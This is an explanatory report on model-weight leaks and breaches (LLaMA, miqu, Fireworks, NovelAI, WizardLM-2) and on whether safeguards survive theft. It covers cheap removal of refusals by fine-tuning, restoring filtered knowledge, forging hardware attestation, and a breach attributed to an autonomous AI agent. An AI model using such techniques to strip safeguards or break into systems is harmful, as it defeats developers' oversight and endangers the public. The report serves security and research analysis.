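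On 6 June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Their letter (U.S. Senate, 2023) put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known the model would spread. They granted that open models help researchers find and fix weaknesses, but argued that, at least for now, a developer could update and control a centralised model more effectively after abuse. Their nine questions included how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to track the copies, and whether it had considered offering access through an API instead. An API would have preserved most of the correction options that Meta lost, but researchers could not have examined the weights.

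The senators complained that LLaMA would write a note pretending to be someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. We can learn little from this comparison about how easily a thief could remove safeguards, because LLaMA was a base model, trained only to continue text, and Meta had not taught it to refuse requests. Alpaca's public demonstration had a content filter and watermarked its output, but both safeguards ran on Stanford's server. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that people could avoid them by training their own version. The team later shut the demonstration down, partly because the filter was inadequate.

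Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accused the senators of a "politics of intimidation" against open source. His article, *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, appeared on R Street's site and ran in full in VentureBeat. When VentureBeat asked about the letter, Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. The senators had asked for answers by 15 June, and Meta does not appear to have published any.

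Six weeks after the letter, on 18 July, Meta released Llama 2 for research and commercial use. Anyone could have the weights except companies with more than 700 million monthly users, a rule aimed mainly at Meta's largest competitors. The leak contributed to this decision. LeCun told Goldman that Meta's leaders were surprised by the demand for the leaked model, and that people wrote to say it could be the basis of an industry. The leaders then debated each week whether to publish the next model. But Meta might have published Llama 2 anyway, because LeCun already favoured openness and the company needed a way to catch up with rivals that were well ahead.

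### Did the predicted abuse arrive?

The Verge quoted the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish, who wrote after the leak, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." Willison listed romance scams, hate speech, disinformation and automated radicalisation among the possible harms, and pointed out that companies like OpenAI had now lost the limited control they once had over such uses.

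Kapoor and Narayanan doubted that the leak would lead to a wave of malicious use. They wrote that people had been predicting one for some time and that slightly weaker models had been public for years, but they knew of no documented case apart from a research study. They argued that the cost of writing lies is not what limits a disinformation campaign, and that a spammer's main problem is finding the few people who will fall for the scam. They based the second point on a paper, but Jenna Burrell, who had studied Nigerian scammers at first hand, considered its assumptions false. Kapoor and Narayanan added her objections and agreed that these were a compelling reason not to rely on the paper. They also said people should reconsider the risk if there were still no reports of malicious use after a few months.

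Three months later, the senators found few examples of misuse, though they had good reason to look for them. They cited people who had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Alpaca's incorrect and troubling answers. Their warnings about spammers and cybercriminals were still predictions. Users had also prompted BasedGPT to produce hate speech, but its maker said he had downloaded LLaMA legitimately, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

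Goldman's November 2024 retrospective mentions Ladish's warning but no wave of spam from the leaked model. It also cites a Reuters report that China's army had built military applications on an early version of Llama, but does not connect that work to the leaked files. By then, Meta had been publishing Llama weights for more than a year.

The forecasts of an immediate flood of abuse therefore look wrong, though some abuse may have gone unnoticed. Matt Salganik, a colleague of Kapoor and Narayanan, asked them whether malicious use might be harder to detect than students' cheating. They replied that software can recognise machine-written text fairly well in large quantities. But to link that text to LLaMA, the software would also have to identify which model wrote it, and Meta had no record of what people asked the leaked copies.

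The lack of visible abuse is also a poor guide to what would happen if someone leaked a frontier model today. The leaked models were roughly as capable as GPT-3, and spammers could already use ChatGPT or a slightly weaker open model. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark worried, in a newsletter quoted by CyberScoop, that because nobody fully knows what such models can do, each one that spreads widely brings another chance of releasing a dangerous ability. LLaMA's apparent harmlessness does not refute this, since the danger may come from a later, more capable model.

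### Did the leak help research?

Supporters of open models had a good argument that researchers need weights. Kapoor and Narayanan explained that some questions about bias and safety, and about whether a language model builds an internal model of the world, require access to a model's insides, not just an API. Taori and colleagues added that academics had lacked an accessible model close to the commercial ones, and that Alpaca would let them run controlled experiments.

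However, these benefits came mostly from Meta's original offer. *Runaway LLaMA* favors openness but notes the irony that bad actors would use the leaked weights while conscientious researchers respected Meta's terms, as the Stanford team did when it withheld Alpaca's weights. The leak mainly helped people whom Meta had not approved or who did not want to wait. Some of them helped everyone else. Presser found better settings, for example, and the many new users gave programmers a reason to make the models run on cheap machines. The leak's largest benefit may have been its influence on the release of Llama 2.

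Biderman also saw a downside for researchers. She told The Verge that if people did not respect good-faith attempts to share technology, companies would find it harder to release anything. Meta instead made its next model far easier to get, though other companies may still have become more cautious about sharing weights with academics.

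## What do later leaks and breaches of model weights show?

Less than a year after the LLaMA leak, the weights of a model from the French developer Mistral AI leaked through one of the few customers Mistral had shared it with. In October 2026, intruders broke into Fireworks AI, an American company that hosts models for other businesses, and gained access to the weights of some customers' models, which they may have stolen.

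### Mistral's leaked model

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. VentureBeat reported that an anonymous user, possibly the same person, linked to it on 4chan that day. The model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and people guessed that its name stood for "Mistral quantized". Some suspected Mistral of leaking it for publicity.

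A few days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked the model. Mensch called it an old model. Mistral had built it from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, to start working with selected customers quickly. Its main training ended in September 2023, on the day Mistral released its first public model.

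The old model matched or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published, on most measures in early tests by enthusiasts, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. On one benchmark, only GPT-4 beat it. The tests were informal, but they suggest that a leaked copy several months old can still compete with its developer's current models.

The copy was quantized to make it smaller, like the versions of LLaMA that people ran on laptops. Quantization replaces each weight with a small whole number and stores one scale for each group of weights. Suppose a group contains the weights 0.35, 0.31, −0.12 and 0.07, and the program uses four bits for each, enough for the whole numbers from −8 to 7. It sets the scale at 0.05 so that the largest weight becomes 7. The others, divided by 0.05 and rounded, become 6, −2 and 1. When the model runs, the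 program multiplies these whole numbers by the scale and gets 0.35, 0.30, −0.10 and 0.05.

Nobody can undo the rounding, because a stored 6 could have been 0.31 or 0.29. Mistral therefore still had a more precise version than the public did. But this gave it little protection, because a user called 152334H soon converted the leaked files back to a 16-bit format, which did not restore the lost detail but made the model easier to modify. In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the leaked model's Hugging Face page, one user noted that people had already made several such conversions and that others could train on them.

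### What the watermark achieved

Mensch said the leaked copy also contained a watermark, or hidden mark, but Mistral did not explain how it worked. In general, a developer can hide a different pattern in each customer's weights or train the model to respond in a recognizable way to a secret prompt. Either method could identify the customer whose copy leaked.

Mensch knew within days that the leaker worked for a customer, but he did not say how he found out. He may have learned it from the watermark, a confession, or a call from the customer. Users had already guessed, without using a watermark, that the model came from Mistral.

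One user in the discussion asked whether the leaker had quantized the model to remove the watermark. Another replied that Mistral itself had given quantized copies to its partners, which fits Mensch's description of the leaked version as quantized and watermarked. It is unclear whether the watermark survived other people's later changes to the model.

A watermark cannot stop anyone from copying a file. Mistral's watermark, like the identifier in the LLaMA torrent, did not deter the leaker, who may not have known about it. After the leak, it could help Mistral decide which customer to trust less, but it could not switch off the copies or stop people from using them.

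### Mistral's response and the copies that remain

Mensch suggested on the leaked model's page that the poster "might consider attribution", but did not demand its removal. The Decoder saw no sign that Mistral planned to take the model down. The company had little to gain from trying, because it had already moved on to better models and the leak had brought it much favourable attention. The case therefore does not show whether a determined recall would have worked.

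After the leak, one user asked Mensch to release the full-precision version, since the model had already leaked. Another angrily objected that this was an early-access model, which might have deep faults that had led Mistral to hold it back. There is no evidence of such faults. But companies give customers early access partly to find faults, so a leak at that stage can spread a version with undiscovered problems.

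Hugging Face still hosted modified versions of miqu in August 2026, two and a half years after the leak. One uploader, wolfram, made a larger model, *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, by repeating some of miqu's layers, without further training. Miqu processes text through 80 layers in sequence. The new model runs the first 40, then layers 20 to 60, then layers 40 to 80, for a total of 120 layers and about 103 billion weights. Wolfram also offers a version with 120 billion weights and another that blends miqu with a different model.

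The page has a joking disclaimer telling people not to use the model because it contains leaked weights. The uploader then seriously argues that a machine's output cannot be copyrighted, so nobody can restrict how people use weights once they have the files. Meta evidently disagreed, since it sent copyright notices over LLaMA.

Anyone who wants miqu can still get it, but the 103-billion-weight version had 28 downloads in the previous month, and wolfram recommends Mistral's newer official models instead. The download figure is only a hint that interest in miqu has faded, because other versions may be more popular.

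### The Fireworks breaches

Fireworks runs AI models, many of them open-weight, for more than 10,000 customers. Customers can also train models on its machines, so Fireworks holds weights that they have not published.

On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. In its first bulletin, the company said that the intruder had reached API keys and other secrets in a limited number of customer accounts. At the time, it had no evidence that the intruder had accessed customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic (the requests customers send to a model and the model's answers). David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, compares this bulletin with Fireworks' update of 9 November. By then the company had brought in Unit 42, an investigations team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks. In the update, Fireworks said that the intruder had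 also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights.

Fireworks issued the two bulletins a month apart, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews (杨, 2026). The first was not necessarily wrong, because the company had reported only what it had found so far. But a customer who took it to mean its weights were safe would have lost a month in which to prepare for their misuse, unless Fireworks had warned it privately.

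A second breach began in between, on 23 October, when attackers hit an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day, the intruder used the provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran an "unauthorized workload that led to additional customer data impact", according to the company's account quoted in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that this breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, in an article republished as Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day, and it had seen no further successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October.

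Customers learned in stages what they had lost. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) explains that on the evening of 2 November, Fireworks told Notion, a maker of workplace software, that intruders had accessed a small set of its data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the next morning, and the day after that it deleted everything it had stored there. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the intruders might have accessed customer data too, and on 8 November it confirmed which dataset was affected, one that included transcripts of chats with Notion's AI. Notion's deletion could not remove any copies the intruders had already made.

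### What remains unknown about the weights

Fireworks has not named the customers whose weights the intruder reached or said which models they were. The meaning of "incomplete" is also unclear. 杨 describes the weights as unfinished, as if training were still under way, while *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) uses a word that could also mean part of each file was missing.

Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, and a copy from near the end usually works almost as well as the finished model. A file with missing layers, by contrast, probably won't run at all. But if the customer was fine-tuning an open-weight model, a thief might be able to fill the gaps with layers from the published version. Most of the model's abilities would then have been public already, and the customer would mainly have lost whatever its own data had added.

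It is also uncertain whether anyone copied the weights. Greig writes that the criminals stole data, but reports on the bulletin describe the weights as accessed or affected. An intruder who can open a file can normally copy it, so affected customers would be wise to assume that the weights were copied. No reports have emerged of the weights appearing online or for sale.

The intruders may have wanted access to the models rather than the weights. Fireworks connected the attack to a known criminal group that makes money from LLMjacking. In this scheme, criminals steal a company's credentials and sell access to its language models, while the company pays the bill. Google's threat researchers and Mandiant, its incident-response firm, have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day and as much as $1 million in total for one organisation. With stolen access, the criminals don't need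 their own hardware, as they would to run stolen weights. As with Mythos Preview, the victim can end the access by revoking the credentials.

If the criminals reached weights while looking for something else, a thief who wanted weights could presumably have done the same. Fireworks has not disclosed how the criminals first got its credentials. Bloomberg reported that Fireworks had linked the criminal group to the early October breach but did not say who was responsible for the second. Fireworks's investigation was still open in November.

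Fireworks responded by replacing credentials, removing unnecessary privileges and isolating the affected systems. It also temporarily disabled self-service dataset uploads and downloads for some services. Its main services keep no prompts or answers by default, and the company found no evidence that any had leaked. Weights can't be protected this way, because a host has to store a model to run it.

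A host can follow all of a developer's instructions and still lose the weights. Businesses that fine-tune models on a service like Fireworks are in the same position as the developer, even if they think of themselves as customers. Their sole control of the weights depends on the host's security, and may also depend on the security of companies they have never heard of, such as the cloud provider in the second breach.

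Some customers also lost control of data on their own systems. On 7 October, a day after Fireworks began containing the breach, someone used Fireworks' credentials to read driver's licence data that Uber kept in a cloud environment it had built for Fireworks. Uber did not learn of this until 9 October. Its alerts did not go off, understandably, because the credentials were valid. David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused the incidents at Uber, Notion and the coding company Cursor.

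### Three shorter cases

In April 2024 a team of Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and took them down within about a day. The team said on X that it had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output and would release the models again after running it. But other people had already downloaded the weights, and they reposted them on Hugging Face, as the original licence allowed. Microsoft does not appear to have released the models again.

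This case is a fairer test of recall than miqu was, because the developer wanted the model back and acted quickly. It shows that even a one-day delay can be too long for a recall to work. But Microsoft does not seem to have pursued the people who reposted the weights, and a missed test is a weaker reason to chase copies than a known danger would be.

In October 2022, intruders broke into the private code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sells AI writing and image generation, and stole files. The company had launched a generator of anime-style pictures days earlier. It confirmed the breach and described the leaked material as proprietary software and source code. The files that spread online also included the image model's weights, which hobbyists blended into many later models. NovelAI stayed in business and later trained better models, but people with the leaked files could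 use the old one without a subscription.

In July 2026 intruders broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the entire attack, from start to finish, to an autonomous AI agent system. The attack reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, but was still checking whether the attack had affected partner or customer data. Fireworks' first bulletin is a reason to be cautious about such early findings.

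The table compares the four cases in which outsiders obtained weights or may have done so.

| Case | Route out | Time to public spread | Response | Copies remaining | Safeguards affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Intruders in the company's code repositories | Days | Confirmed the breach; later trained new models | Many, including blends with other models | Limits on who could use the image model |
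| miqu, 2024 | Employee of an early-access customer | Same day | Confirmed the leak; asked for credit, not removal | Modified versions still on Hugging Face in August 2026 | Choice of customers; withdrawal; updates |
| WizardLM-2, 2024 | Published by the developer by mistake | Immediate | Took the weights down within about a day | Reposted copies | Testing before release; recall |
| Fireworks, 2026 | Stolen credentials; possibly also a breached cloud provider | No public spread reported | Replaced credentials, isolated systems, told customers | Unknown | Customers' sole control of some incomplete models |

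None of these developers got their weights back once they were public, and only Microsoft made much effort to. The three public cases are also a poor guide to how dangerous a leak could be, because the models had modest capabilities and the people who spread them mostly wanted to use them for entertainment or experiments.

### The public record of thefts

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stated that there had been no "confirmed, publicly documented" theft of model weights as of December 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel.

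The leaks of LLaMA and miqu do not contradict this finding. In both cases the weights apparently came from someone with legitimate access, so these were leaks rather than thefts, and the same report mentions leaks separately. The release of WizardLM-2 was a mistake by its own developer.

NovelAI is harder to reconcile with the finding, because an intruder took the weights and the public could download them. One possible explanation is that the company's statement referred to software and source code and never clearly confirmed the theft of the weights. Another is that Bengio and colleagues were writing about general-purpose AI, with a focus on risks at the frontier, whereas NovelAI's model was a small company's generator of anime pictures. It seems safest to read the finding as being about the leading general-purpose models.

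Fireworks has confirmed that an unauthorised outsider reached model weights it held. According to Bengio and colleagues, no one had confirmed even that much by December 2025. But Fireworks has not said that the intruder took a working model, and there is no sign that the weights belonged to a frontier model. By early December 2026, no developer had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's complete weights.

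### Thefts that nobody reports

The record of known leaks and breaches does not rule out thefts that stayed secret. A thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place, and the developer's service continues as usual, so a developer that doesn't notice the intrusion or the download may never learn of the theft.

The public learned about the LLaMA, miqu and NovelAI leaks because somebody posted the files. A thief who wants an advantage over others has good reason to keep the weights secret, because publishing them would give competitors the same model and alert the developer, who could then look for the way in and close it.

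Even a developer that discovers a theft might keep quiet to avoid embarrassment or because investigators ask it to. But many laws require companies to report the loss of personal data. Uber, for example, filed notices about its drivers' data with state attorneys general. If an intruder takes only weights, the developer may have to notify fewer people. Many details of the Fireworks breaches are public partly because customers such as Notion had to warn their own users.

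If no thefts have been publicly confirmed, that is good evidence against many thefts of the kind that usually come to light, such as those by people who post the files, but weak evidence against thefts by careful thieves who keep the files to themselves. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten thefts have taken place and each has a 5% chance of being publicly confirmed. The chance that none has been confirmed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If each theft instead had a 50% chance of confirmation, the chance would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

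Such thefts may not have happened. A lack of known cases is even more likely if there have been none, and frontier developers guard their weights much more closely than Mistral guarded a model it had already given to customers. But a developer that plans its safeguards around the known cases will prepare mainly for obvious leaks. The Fireworks breach may better show how a quiet theft would look to the company affected. Its investigators already knew about the intruder, but needed weeks to establish that the intruder had reached customers' weights.

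## Can safeguards built into the weights survive theft?

A thief who copies a model's weights can run them without the developer's filters, monitors and account checks. Only the safeguards trained into the weights, such as refusing to help with weapons, are sure to be copied with them. If these were hard to remove, the developer would still have one protection after losing sole control of the weights.

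At present, a capable thief can probably remove safeguards built into the weights. Removing a model's refusals is cheap. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's training works better, but researchers have restored missing knowledge in small models for less than $100 in computing. Developers can also lock weights so that they run only with a secret key or on approved hardware. A stolen copy is then useless unless the thief gets past the lock.

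### Why refusals come off cheaply

Developers train a language model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text, and it picks up most of its knowledge and skills. Post-training, which is much shorter, teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them.

Refusal training changes when a model uses an ability, but leaves the ability largely in place. To restore its use, a thief only has to fine-tune the stolen model to reverse this short final stage of training, and keeps the benefit of the expensive training that came before. If the model had never learned the ability, the thief would have to train it in.

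In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. They gave each model a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, based on how fully and convincingly it complied with harmful requests. They counted an attack only if the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than 10%. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. That includes five versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had modified specifically to resist tampering.

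The 10% limit matters because crude tampering can ruin a model. Without the limit, some models looked more harmful but had lost so much ability that their answers might have been of little practical use. A careless thief could damage a stolen copy this way, but could start again from the original file.

Refusals can also disappear by accident. Hossain and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on harmless material weakened a model's safeguards. A thief who only wanted to adapt a stolen model to an ordinary task might therefore make it more dangerous without meaning to.

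Claims that safeguards resist tampering warrant some caution. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. (Each step adjusts the weights slightly after processing a batch of examples.) When other researchers attacked the defences, the best ones lasted only several hundred steps.

### Deep Ignorance

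The most ambitious attempt to remove an ability, as opposed to suppressing it, began before the model had learned it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered the pretraining text so that their models never saw most of the dangerous material. (This is Kyle O'Brien of the research group EleutherAI, not the lead author of *Deployment corrections*.)

The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. As a stand-in for real weapons instructions, it used fairly harmless technical biology related to biological weapons, such as facts about how viruses mutate. The strictest filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a long list, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. In the final phase, a gentler version used a second program to keep harmless documents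 that would otherwise have been discarded. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on questions they had to answer without seeing a list of options, but their general knowledge did not suffer. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on text from the field they had filtered out. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods that developers apply after pretraining.

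One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. It worked about as well as filtering until someone changed the weights. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text that wasn't focused on biology soon made it ineffective. Such text could hardly have taught the models the missing answers, so the knowledge must still have been in them. The same fine-tuning did not give the filtered models that knowledge.

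Filtering failed when the missing information was in the prompt. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models each one with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well with the passage because they could still read and reason. Adding circuit breaking prevented them from doing so well, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a helpful passage. The researchers note that people who can find such a passage could also read it themselves, so the model may add little. It could add more if it is much better than its user at putting scattered facts together.

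The team also trained the models on false biology documents, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. This often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. The documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

### What it costs to restore the knowledge

Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text each of these models was trained on. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the price of one full run at about $50 and conclude that undoing the safeguard would cost less than $100.

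Fine-tuning costs grow roughly in proportion to the size of the model and the amount of text. A model 100 times as large would therefore cost about $5,000 to fine-tune on the same text, or $50,000 on ten times as much text. An organisation with enough money to steal and run a frontier model could pay either amount.

An attacker may find suitable text harder to get than computing power. The dataset that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues used to attack their own models is part of a set of materials that cost over $200,000 to make, and it covers only a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. Collecting the dangerous material itself would take more expertise. That might be beyond a hobbyist with a leaked copy, but a state weapons programme might already have what it needed.

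Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested a case where the data left out of training is easy to find. They trained models that predict the properties of proteins, leaving out proteins from viruses, and then fine-tuned them on the missing sequences. This restored almost all of the lost performance and cost only $47 to $79 in computing, even for the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters. Developers of biological models have relied heavily on this kind of filtering, but it offers weak protection if the missing sequences are in public databases.

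### Attempts to make ignorance last longer

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to improve on the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, so that a model could still learn from the harmless parts of a page. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they filtered whole documents, the figure was about one-thirtieth.

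Undoing the effect of filtering took 13 times as much text as undoing a standard method of "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. The effect also grew with model size, which is encouraging for frontier developers, although their models are far larger than any in the experiment.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one. A model with about a billion parameters needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone, 0.15 million after filtering followed by unlearning, and 2.09 million after filtering with suppression during training. Adding suppression increased the amount needed about twentyfold over filtering alone, compared with threefold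 for their smallest model.

However, two million tokens is only about as much text as sixteen novels. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning, the suppressed model also lost its advantage over word-by-word filtering on medical questions. Their figures are not comparable with the much larger 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* because the experiments used different tests. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens a model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model could answer questions.

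In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that models are slow to retrain because they lack knowledge. Different weights can produce the same answers. For example, if a model always multiplies two weights together, 6 and 4 give the same result as 12 and 2. Replacing one pair with the other does not change the model's answers, but it may change the speed of fine-tuning, which adjusts each weight separately.

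Rosati and colleagues rewrote the *Deep Ignorance* models in this way and fine-tuned them for 293 steps. As published, the filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the training questions, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model. After rewriting, the filtered model reached 69.3%. Rewriting the unfiltered model could also make it learn more slowly than the filtered one. They conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance after accounting for these changes in learning speed.

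The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The team ran each test only three times and stopped long before 10,000 steps. On questions outside the training set, the rewritten filtered model still trailed the unfiltered one, by 54% to 60%. But the result shows that some of the measured resistance came from how the developers happened to store the model, which a thief can change with almost no effort. The paper also gives a mathematical example of a simple model that contains no information about the forbidden answers yet learns them in a single step, so proving that a model lacks this information does not prove that it will learn it slowly.

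Filtering is the most durable of these safeguards. It could make a leaked model less useful to people without data or expertise, but it protects much less against a well-resourced thief.

### The developer loses the ability too

Filtering changes the developer's own model as well as any stolen copy. Few customers would miss detailed knowledge of biological weapons, but filtering can also make the model worse at related subjects. In experiments by Glarou and Jaggi, for example, models with less medical knowledge also did worse on biology questions.

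Removing dangerous capabilities would make a model much less useful when those capabilities are in programming and computer security. A version of Claude Mythos Preview that could not find software flaws would be less dangerous if stolen, but Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing would have had little reason to want it.

Hacking skills may also be harder to filter out. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts because these come from a small share of the training documents. The ability to find security flaws probably draws on a general understanding of code, which a model can learn from millions of ordinary programs. The experiments described above removed knowledge of biology or medicine, so they don't show whether filtering would work for hacking.

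A developer could train two models, one on filtered data for the public and one on all the data for trusted users. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a cheaper method that trains only one. The developer steers the sensitive knowledge into one part of the weights during training, then deletes that part to make the public version. In a test on biology knowledge, the deletion removed most of it, though slightly less than filtering did.

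But the complete model is then the one worth stealing. Having two versions helps only if the developer guards the complete one better, perhaps by keeping it on fewer machines, or if the thief takes the incomplete one by mistake.

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues propose taking advantage of this weakness by keeping sensitive facts in a separate database, which the developer would let the model consult only for trusted users. A thief would then need both the weights and the database. This could work for facts, but a database is a poor substitute for a skill like programming.

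### Locking the weights to a key

A lock would stop a thief from running the model, so it would help even if the model kept all its abilities. The simplest lock is a program that checks for permission before it starts the model. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) dismiss this approach in *OML* because anyone with the files can find the check and delete it.

Other schemes change the weights themselves. *Deep-Lock* (2020) scrambles them with a secret key, and the model gives very inaccurate answers without the right key. The scheme assumes that the thief has the file but not the key. Running the model requires both, so the machine that runs it has to protect both from the thief.

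Attackers have sometimes succeeded without direct access to the key. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) describes HPNN, a scheme that relies on a key held inside a device. Researchers recovered information about the key by studying the locked model and its answers.

TaylorMLP, a different kind of scheme, is meant to keep the original weights hidden. The developer instead publishes substitute numbers that produce the same answers but make the model up to eight times slower. In *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) recovered the original weights. They criticize designers of such schemes for offering informal arguments for security instead of proofs.

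Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, has much better mathematical foundations. The model's owner would hold the only key that could decrypt its answers. But Cheng and colleagues estimate that it often multiplies the computation required by 1,000 to 100,000, which rules it out for large language models.

They also offer a less demanding alternative, a watermark that secret prompts reveal. Inspectors can use the prompts to find public services that run the model without permission. But like the watermark in miqu, this one would not stop a thief who ran the copy in private.

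### Secure hardware

Confidential computing is the most practical way to lock a large model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how it works on Nvidia's chips. The hardware isolates the model from the rest of the machine and encrypts the weights as they travel between chips, so even the software that manages the machine can't read them. Before the system releases the keys, the processor and the graphics chips must each pass a check called attestation, by producing a signed report showing that they are genuine and in a secure state.

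If a developer also stored the weights only in encrypted form, an intruder who copied the files couldn't use them without the keys. Someone who had used stolen credentials to read a host's storage, as may have happened at Fireworks, would have needed to get the keys as well. But encryption would protect only the machines that used it, so a thief could still use an unencrypted copy taken from a researcher's server.

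The hardware is also vulnerable to physical attack. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), manufacturers have given up resistance to such attacks to keep these systems fast, so customers must trust the cloud company to guard the machines. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used less than $1,000 of equipment, much of it second-hand, to observe data passing between a server's processor and its memory. An earlier estimate had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

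The team extracted the secret that Intel's processors use to sign their reports, and could then forge reports. It also passed Nvidia's attestation while running unprotected programs. A developer that trusted attestation alone might send its keys to an impostor's machine. Intel has indicated that a software update cannot fix the underlying encryption in existing processors.

The attack requires physical access to a server, so it would not help someone who broke in over the internet. Intel and AMD say their products are not meant to withstand physical attacks. Some services have responded by checking that a machine is in a trusted data centre, or by approving individual processors. A developer that runs models on its own guarded premises is better protected than one that sends encrypted weights to customers, though employees who can reach the machines are still a risk.

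*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks the most important work in AI security, with help from more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and elsewhere. Wider use of confidential computing came fourth. A tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights, which engineers have yet to design and build, came eighth.

Developers could also tie a model to particular chips. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) distinguishes soft locks, which make a model run slowly on the wrong hardware, from hard locks, which stop it from running. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes chips with tiny physical differences that act as fingerprints, so that a model works properly only on the chip it was prepared for. The company Taalas builds the weights permanently into the chip, which makes the model very fast and hard to copy from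 the chip. But the developer can't update the model without making new chips, so it gives up one correction option to protect the others. A thief could also still steal the file the developer used to make the chip.

A lock adds most protection when the thief needs a separate break-in to defeat it. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 0.05 chance each year that someone steals the file and the same chance that someone steals the key. If the two thefts are independent, the chance of both is 0.0025. If the same administrator's password opens both, the chance could be as high as 0.05, in which case the lock adds no protection. A developer can refuse to issue new keys after a theft, but as *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* points out, this cannot recall weights already extracted.

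### Would good values survive?

Developers also try to give models broader dispositions, such as honesty and concern for people's safety. An unmodified stolen copy would have the same dispositions as the original because its weights are identical. However, it could not reliably detect the theft, since the thief controls its inputs. A request to find flaws in a hospital's network can look the same whether it comes from the hospital's security team or from a criminal posing as a member.

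No one knows whether such values would survive deliberate retraining. The closest good evidence concerns refusals, which do not survive it. Broader values might be sturdier if they affect more of what a model does, or they might be just as fragile. Hossain and colleagues measured only whether models complied with harmful requests, not whether they also became less honest.

Filtering the training data is unlikely to protect a model's values. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that removing toxic and other harmful text from the data did not consistently make a model more resistant to fine-tuning. They suspect this is because a tendency doesn't depend on precise knowledge, as scientific capabilities do. For example, a developer can keep a laboratory technique out of the training data, but any model that understands people will know what lying is.

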